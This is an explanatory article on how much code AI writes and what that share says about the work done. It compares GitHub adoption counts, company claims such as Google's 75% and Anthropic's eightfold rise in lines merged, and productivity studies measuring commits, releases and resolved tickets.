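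Across GitHub as a whole, Claude Code's measured share depends on whether commits or pull requests are counted. In late November 2026, Amplifying found Claude Code's label on 16.9% of a sample of recent public pull requests, and on 3.8 million commits in a week. According to AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026), public GitHub received 57.8 million commits in one week of March. Unless that total has since fallen, Claude Code's label is on less than 7% of commits. Many commits go straight into a project without a pull request, so the two counts cover different work.

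The *Science* estimate is a share of functions, and converting it to a share of lines requires knowing how long AI's functions are compared with people's. Mao and colleagues found no significant difference in length between AI and human files, but they had deliberately chosen human code of similar length for the comparison, so their result doesn't show whether the lengths usually differ. If AI's functions were 1.5 times as long as people's, 29% of functions would be 38% of the lines in functions. If they were two-thirds as long, it would be 21%. The difference in units could therefore explain several points of the gap between the study and the companies, or the gap could be larger when both are measured in lines.

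### Averaging developers or adding up their code

Suppose a company has 100 developers. Twenty of them let AI write 90% of their code, and each produces 4,000 lines in a month. The other 80 let AI write 20%, and each produces 1,000 lines.

Suppose AI writes 90% of the code for 20 developers and 20% for another 80. The average developer's AI share is (20 × 90% + 80 × 20%) / 100, or 34%. But if each group produces 80,000 lines in total, AI writes 72,000 of the first group's lines and 16,000 of the second's, so its share of all the code is 88,000 / 160,000, or 55%.

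Both numbers are correct. The 34% describes the company's developers and the 55% describes its code. They differ because the heavy users produce more code than their colleagues.

The developer surveys produce averages, like the 34%. Daniotti and colleagues (who count functions), Anthropic (which counts lines) and probably Google add up code instead, as in the 55%. Weighting is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the *Science* study's estimate and the companies' figures.

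A few people or projects can dominate a total. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) studied projects created since the end of August 2025. One person had created more of the projects with traces of agents than Microsoft had. RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* examined 15 widely used projects in the first half of 2026. Two of them accounted for 73% of the commits with AI labels, and almost half of the 15 had none.

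### Coding agents in public projects

Robbes and colleagues have repeatedly estimated how many public projects use coding agents. They include only projects with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars, which are bookmarks from GitHub users. The low end of each estimate counts projects that have a settings file for an agent or a commit labelled as made with one, and the high end adds a rough allowance for projects that use agents without leaving either trace.

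| Date | Projects using coding agents |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | 15–19% |
| 21 February 2026 | 22–29% |
| Early April 2026 | 26–33% |
| End of May 2026 | 32–38% |

The October estimate comes from *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), and the May estimate comes from a footnote Robbes and colleagues added to the final version of *Agentic Much?*. The share of projects doubled in less than eight months.

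A project that uses an agent may contain very little AI code. Among the older projects with labelled commits, the median project had labels on about 10% of its commits in April. This helps explain how agents could be present in roughly 30% of these projects when all AI coding tools had labelled only about 5% of public commits in March, by AI Focus' count.

Agent use is much higher in new projects. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 72–76% of the projects created since the end of August 2025 use agents. Among those with labelled commits, the median project had labels on about 30% of its commits, and a quarter of the projects had labels on about 75% or more. The researchers warn that their criteria may inflate these numbers. Projects had to reach 100 commits within seven months, which is easier to do with agents.

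Popular projects use agents too. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 active projects with at least 1,000 stars in October 2026 and found instruction files for coding agents in 26.3% of them. The share rose with popularity, from 23.2% in the least popular group to 59.6% among the 89 projects with the most stars.

All these samples leave out most of public GitHub. Koren and colleagues cite figures showing that only 10.3 million of about 125 million projects had ever received a star. A project without stars might be a student's abandoned exercise from 2016 or an app that an agent built last week for one person. AI's share of new code in such projects could be higher or lower than in the projects researchers usually study.

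### Differences between programming languages

The *Science* study covers only Python, while large companies write code in many languages. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) gives the share of public pull requests that carried an agent's label in July 2026:

| Language | Labelled pull requests |
|---|---|
| Swift | 37.6% |
| TypeScript | 26.7% |
| Python | 23.9% |
| JavaScript | 22.6% |
| Rust | 22.3% |
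| C# | 14.5% |
| Go | 13.9% |
| C | 13.3% |
| C++ | 11.6% |

On these figures, a company with half its pull requests in Python and half in C++ would have labels on about 18% of them, a quarter less than if it used only Python. Zarzycki found a similar pattern in instruction files, which appeared in 40.8% of popular TypeScript projects but only 13.0% of popular C projects.

But the difference nearly disappears among projects that already use agents. Robbes and colleagues found that the median share of AI-assisted commits in such projects was about the same for C, C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. It seems that C and C++ projects are less likely to adopt agents, but use them about as much as other projects once they do. If that also holds inside companies, programming language should make little difference at a company where every engineer has an agent. JetBrains' survey is consistent with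 this, since Java and Python developers gave answers close to the overall average.

Some languages rank differently depending on the method. C# is near the bottom of the table, but it had one of the higher shares of AI-assisted commits in *Agentic Much?*. It was also nearly tied with TypeScript for the highest share in *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which identified AI-written files in the 1,000 top GitHub projects between 2022 and 2025. The shares there ranged from 25% to 45% by language. These are surprisingly high for a period that began when the *Science* team estimated that AI wrote about 5% of American Python functions, so they may include many false alarms. Counting files could also inflate the shares if files partly written by people counted as AI-written.

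Amplifying's numbers can also change quickly. It reported that 30.1% of October pull requests across 32 languages carried a label, with 309% growth for C++ since August. In its late-November sample, which wasn't limited to those languages, only 17.8% did. Amplifying's *Methodology* says the group is still adding agents and refining how it recognises them, and it doesn't publish its exact searches. Some of the growth in C++ may therefore come from better detection.

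Based on programming language alone, a company that writes a lot of C or C++ should have a somewhat lower AI share than public Python code does, while one that mainly writes TypeScript might have a slightly higher share.

### Company code and public code

The *Science* study covers hobbyists, students and professionals, whereas Google and Anthropic count their own staff's code. This leads to several other differences, which don't all affect the AI share in the same direction.

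**Better access to tools should raise a company's share.** A hobbyist may have to manage with a free plan, while an employer can pay for as much use as its engineers need. A company with its own models can also adapt them to its code. The best available test is to look at the companies' public projects, since researchers can compare these with everyone else's using the same method. Robbes and colleagues checked them for files that coding agents use, or for settings that keep such files out of the public copy:

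| Owner | Older projects with signs of agent files | Newer projects with signs of agent files |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | 14.7% of 127,670 | 60.0% of 12,794 |
| Microsoft | 30.7% of 934 | 63.5% of 52 |
| Amazon | 16.6% of 415 | 75.0% of 24 |
| Google | 10.5% of 626 | 44.4% of 9 |

Among older projects, Microsoft's were twice as likely as the average to show signs of agent files. Google's were less likely than average, although the company has its own models and Pichai said that same month that AI generated 75% of its new code. Google's engineers may work differently on public projects, or their internal tools may leave no such files. Robbes and colleagues point out that large organisations as a group were ahead among older projects but not among newer ones, although the samples of newer projects are small.

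**Older code should lower a company's share.** Developers use agents more than twice as often in public projects from the past year as in older ones, and much of a large company's work is on software it began years ago. An agent starting a new program can choose how to organise it, but in an old program its code has to fit thousands of earlier decisions, some of them undocumented. Size seems to matter less than age. Among the older public projects, the largest had the smallest shares of AI-assisted commits, but size made little difference among the newer ones. The age of their code could be one reason why Anthropic, founded in 2021, reports a higher share than Google.

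**Management pressure should raise AI's share of code.** The online shopping company Shopify called the use of AI "a baseline expectation" for all staff, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). Teams had to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire someone. Hobbyists don't face that kind of pressure. It is hard to tell how much the pressure adds, though, because companies that demand AI use usually also pay for the tools.

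**AI may write a smaller share of code where mistakes do more harm, but the evidence is mixed.** If engineers write the riskiest code themselves, such as code that could stop a bank's payments, AI's share of production code should be lower than its share of hobby code. RedMonk found AI labels on fewer than 1% of about 24,000 commits to its 15 important projects, which fits this explanation. But the figure may also be low because RedMonk deliberately favoured projects in C and because some projects tell agents not to add labels. Zarzycki's results suggest the opposite, since the most popular projects, where a mistake would affect the most people, were the most likely to have instructions for agents.

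**The effect of hobbyists and students is unknown.** They have more freedom to let an agent write everything, and GitHub's newcomers did use AI more than its veterans in the *Science* data. But some hobbyists would rather write the code themselves, and students may have to for a course. Amplifying found that agents' pull requests fell by only 11% at weekends, which suggests a lot of the work happens outside office jobs. But agents can also keep working while their users are away, so the small drop doesn't prove hobby use.

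### Differences between companies

Results from AI developers may not apply to other companies, because AI developers' engineers can use new models early and know how they work. Public AI projects only partly support the idea that people who build AI use it more. Robbes and colleagues found that projects about language models were much more likely than others to use agents, but those that used agents had a median share of AI-assisted commits at or slightly below average. The researchers suggest that developers who know agents well may be more likely to switch off the labels that mark commits as AI-assisted.

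Companies also choose different parts of their work to report. Microsoft's 20–30% applied only to some of its projects, according to *Vibe Coding*, so the company-wide share may have been different. The same review reports that agents at Stripe, a payments company, produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code. Calculating the agents' share would require Stripe's total. They would write most of the pull requests if Stripe merged 2,000 a week, but only about a tenth if it merged 13,000. Their share of lines would also depend on how large their pull requests are compared with everyone else's.

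## What an AI share says about the work done

AI may generate 75% of Google's new code without doing 75% of the programming there. Equating the two assumes that lines of code measure work, that the company produces about as much code as it would without AI, and that the time people spend specifying, reviewing and fixing code doesn't count as work.

For example, an engineer at the online shop might work 40 hours a week, with 12 spent writing code and 28 spent working out what to build, reading her colleagues' changes, testing, and tracking down faults. If an agent takes over 75% of the writing, the AI share of her code is 75%, but she saves 9 hours, or 22.5% of her week. If she spends those 9 hours on more of the same mix of work, her output rises to 40/31, or 1.29 times what it was.

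In general:

**output compared with before = 1 / (1 − writing's share of her time × AI share)**

With an AI share of 75%, her output would quadruple only if writing code were her whole job. If coding takes 30% of her time, even an AI share of 100% would raise her output to only 1.43 times its original level. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the share of total time that part takes. The formula also assumes that the agent's code takes none of her time. If she needs 4 extra hours a week to instruct the agent and check what it wrote, she saves 5 hours instead of 9, and her output rises to only 1.14 times its original level.

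### Work that adds no lines

Lines of code are a poor measure of effort, whether a person or an AI writes them. If an agent writes 30 lines where a person would have written 20, all 30 count toward the AI share. The count also leaves out work that produces no code, such as a day a person spends finding out that a new feature isn't needed.

Counting lines can also understate what AI does. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, when the company would normally expect two to three days, and the fix may have added hardly any code. Claude's automatic code reviews don't add to its share of lines either. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught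 about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

So AI's share of the work could be higher or lower than its share of the lines of code. A better test is to compare how much people produce with and without AI.

### The 3.6% in the Science study

Daniotti and colleagues made this comparison for the American developers in their study. They used a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity changes with another. The preprint gives the equation, which in words is:

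**log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + error**

β measures how strongly a developer's commits in a quarter rise with her AI share. The developer effect absorbs lasting differences between people, so a prolific programmer who likes AI doesn't distort the result. The quarter effect absorbs changes that affect everyone at once. The estimate therefore compares the same developer in quarters when she used more AI and quarters when she used less.

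An increase in the AI share from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. If AI had done 29% of the work and developers had kept working the same hours, output should have risen by about 41%, because 1 / 0.71 is 1.41. The measured rise in commits is less than a tenth of that.

AI code in 2024 seems mostly to have replaced code that people would otherwise have written. If functions grew at the same rate as commits, 100 functions became 103.6. AI wrote 30 of them and people wrote the other 73.6, about a quarter fewer than before. The developers may have spent the time they saved on something that GitHub doesn't record, including time off.

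Experienced developers accounted for the whole gain. For them, an AI share of 29% was associated with 6.2% more commits. The researchers found no significant effect for early-career developers, even though AI wrote a larger share of their code. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI code and spot its mistakes.

The 3.6% is probably too low. To follow each developer over time, the researchers averaged the classifier's results over eight functions, so one wrong label could change a developer's estimated share a lot. Random errors like these make a real relationship look weaker, and Daniotti and colleagues found larger effects when they averaged over more functions. Experiments that gave AI to only some programmers also found larger effects. Their average result implies a gain of 6.0% to 15.7% at a 29% share, still far below 41%, though the experiments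 measured how quickly people finished tasks rather than how many commits they made.

The regression could overstate AI's effect. A developer who starts an ambitious new project may use more AI and also commit more, and the regression would credit AI with all of the increase. When the researchers repeated the analysis on data from before 2022, the false "AI" labels in those years showed no significant link with more commits. This makes it less likely that the classifier mistakes the style of busy programmers for AI, but it doesn't rule out the effect of new projects.

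### From written code to released software

A commit is still an early stage of software production. Users get the software only when someone publishes a release, a packaged version with its own number. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed AI's effect from lines of code to releases, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They combined public activity with Microsoft's confidential records of who used GitHub Copilot, and identified users of Claude Code and Codex from traces in public projects.

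They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never visibly did and who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Controls from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. The researchers then compared each developer's activity with her own average over the 11 weeks before adoption. These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after it:

| What they counted | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
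|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Developers can also hand whole tasks to agents that work unsupervised. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the combined effect of all three kinds of tool was that developers changed 17.3 times as many lines and published 1.3 times as many releases. An AI share based on lines covers only the top row of this table, where the effect is largest.

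Agents tend to write wordier code than people, which inflates the top row. But wordiness can't explain the decline from commits to releases, since each commit counts once, whatever its length. The decline also appears with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Calling the increase at one stage G (3.28 for the 228% rise in lines), their fitted values give:

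**increase at the next stage = (0.75 / G³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)**

For autocomplete, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. Applied four more times, it predicts 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.10. Even if G were infinite, so that writing code took no effort, the formula would give only 1.59 times as many files and 1.09 times as many releases. More code alone would therefore make almost no further difference. Agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help with the stages after writing.

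The researchers kept the model simple and don't claim to have identified the true process. They fitted two numbers to five measurements and held human effort at the later stages fixed, though a real developer can use the time she saves for reviewing.

The size of the measured effects is also uncertain. People often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, so the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run the same way on any computer. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted it. Docker itself may have caused some of that rise, but a similar part of the 109% could have nothing to do with AI. The percentages are averages across developers, so somebody who goes from one commit to three counts as much as a full-time professional. Among the most active quarter of developers, agents raised commits by 62%, compared with 217% among the least active.

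The estimate for releases is the least reliable. It covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting a tool, and it ranges from 29% for Claude Code to almost zero for Codex. The adopters began using these tools in 2025, so the results don't cover the newest agents.

Demirer and colleagues then looked for the extra software in app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The researchers measured use by the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months, and that total didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

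### What happened inside 718 companies

Those results come from public projects, not private company code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) draws on records from Jellyfish, a service that companies use to monitor their engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events at 718 companies, including code changes, calendar entries and progress on assigned tasks.

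Companies adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some. Chen and Stratton compared the change at each company after adoption with the change over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted the tools. Autocomplete and chat assistants had small effects. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

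The researchers measured finished work by counting resolved issues. An issue is a ticket for a bug or feature, which the company closes once the code is running in production. The number of resolved issues rose slightly after companies adopted agents, but too little to distinguish from no change, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tickets didn't seem to get bigger either, judging by a model that used each ticket to predict how long it would take to resolve.

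Code review appears to account for much of the difference. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. In her 40-hour week, the engineer typed less, but she or a colleague had more to read.

The 30% and the 741% in Demirer and colleagues' table describe different groups. Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a company that had bought a tool, including engineers who rarely opened it. Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had chosen to use one. Both studies found that the effect gets smaller at stages closer to finished software.

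The November update to the economists' paper extends the data to August 2026 and covers 445 million events at 655 companies, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Woodruff, a software developer, had argued that people can't read code as fast as AI now produces it, and he thinks the new version supports him.

### Eight times the code at Anthropic

Anthropic's own numbers are far larger. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rise began in 2025 and steepened in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own.

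A high AI share need not mean fewer lines from other sources. Given the eightfold rise, an engineer now merges 800 lines for every 100 she merged in 2024. If Claude wrote at least 80% of them, or 640, then up to 160 lines are not attributed to Claude, which is as much as 1.6 times her entire output in 2024.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Anthropic's engineers type 60% more than they used to, because of the build-generated lines and the gaps in the company's records. An invented breakdown shows how these could change the picture:

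| Origin of the lines | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to Claude | 3 | 648 |
| Written by Claude but missed by the records | 11 | 40 |
| Build-generated | 6 | 48 |
| Typed by people | 80 | 64 |
| **Total** | **100** | **800** |

Here the lines not attributed to Claude rise from 97 to 152, while the lines people type fall from 80 to 64. If there had been fewer missed and build-generated lines, the number of typed lines would have risen instead, and the published figures are consistent with either case. The 1.6 is approximate because the calculation multiplies a figure for the typical engineer over a quarter by a share for the whole company in May.

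The figures do rule out that Claude took over 80% of a fixed amount of coding. Some of its code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so the company would probably have left the errors unfixed. Those fixes raise Claude's share of the code without taking any work away from an engineer.

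The same uncertainty applies to Google. Its 75% AI share doesn't show whether the amount of code from other sources has changed since engineers began using AI. That amount would be the same as before if Google's total output had quadrupled, and a quarter of what it was if the total hadn't changed.

Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026, it asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, compared with having no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

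The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the comparison. It also cites research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR trial with tools from early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. One of the study's authors told Fortune that developers spent much of their time cleaning up the AI's code. The tools have improved a lot since, so the 19% is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

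### How much of the output depends on AI

There is another way to define AI's share of the work, which is to ask how much of today's output would be missing without AI. If people produce g times as much with AI as they would without it, the missing part is 1 − 1/g. A fourfold gain means that three-quarters of the output depends on AI. Applied to the results above, this gives:

| Output | With AI compared with without | Part that depends on AI |
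|---|---|---|
| Commits at a 29% AI share, Daniotti and colleagues | 1.036 times | 3% |
| Issues resolved, Chen and Stratton | At most 1.12 times | At most 11% |
| Releases, Demirer and colleagues | 1.3 times | 23% |
| Commits, Demirer and colleagues | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Staff's own estimate, Anthropic | About 4 times | About 75% |
| Lines changed, Demirer and colleagues | 17.3 times | 94% |

By this definition, AI's share of the code on GitHub in 2024 greatly overstates its share of the work, since AI wrote 29% of the functions but only about 3% of the commits depended on it. The two shares might be close at Anthropic, where the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain implies that 75% of their output depends on AI, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged lines. But the fourfold estimate comes from a poll whose result the company considers too high. If the true gain were twofold, half of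 the output would depend on AI.

Anthropic may also benefit more from AI than the companies in Chen and Stratton's data because it has early access to new models and a young codebase. But the difference could come mostly from the methods, since Chen and Stratton counted finished tasks at hundreds of companies against a comparison group, while Anthropic asked people for their impressions.

### Directing instead of typing

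A high AI share still reflects a change in how engineers work, even if the company releases no more software than before. An engineer who has AI write 5% of her code still types nearly all of it, but at 80% she contributes to the code mostly by deciding what she wants, describing it, and judging the result.

Anthropic has some evidence of this change. One employee said they had last written code themselves about five months earlier. Staff have also had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without needing corrections in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged what counted as success, so the exact rate is less certain than the fact that it rose.

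Evidence from other companies seems at first to contradict this. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton sorted about 17 million tickets from 500 companies by the kind of work they described. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's tasks were coding jobs that needed little knowledge of their company. That share rose by one percentage point after companies adopted Copilot or Cursor, though it should have fallen if AI had freed engineers to plan and make decisions.

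However, a ticket records what a company asks for, not how the engineer does it. "Fix the export button" is a coding task whether she writes the code herself or tells an agent to do it. The result also covers interactive tools, and Chen and Stratton warn that agents may have very different effects. Engineers could well be doing the same kinds of tasks as before but spending much less of that time typing.

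Using AI does not necessarily lighten developers' work. Scientific American reports that they still have to adapt AI code to unusual cases and check carefully that it works as intended. It also cites research at one American technology company where employees with AI took on more tasks and worked faster. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck in its own work, so its output may now depend more on reading code well than on writing it quickly.

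AI is also moving into the later stages of the work. At Anthropic, for example, Claude reviews code. If AI takes over more of the testing and reviewing there, people's work could change a great deal, even though the AI share of the code is already above 80% and can't rise much further.
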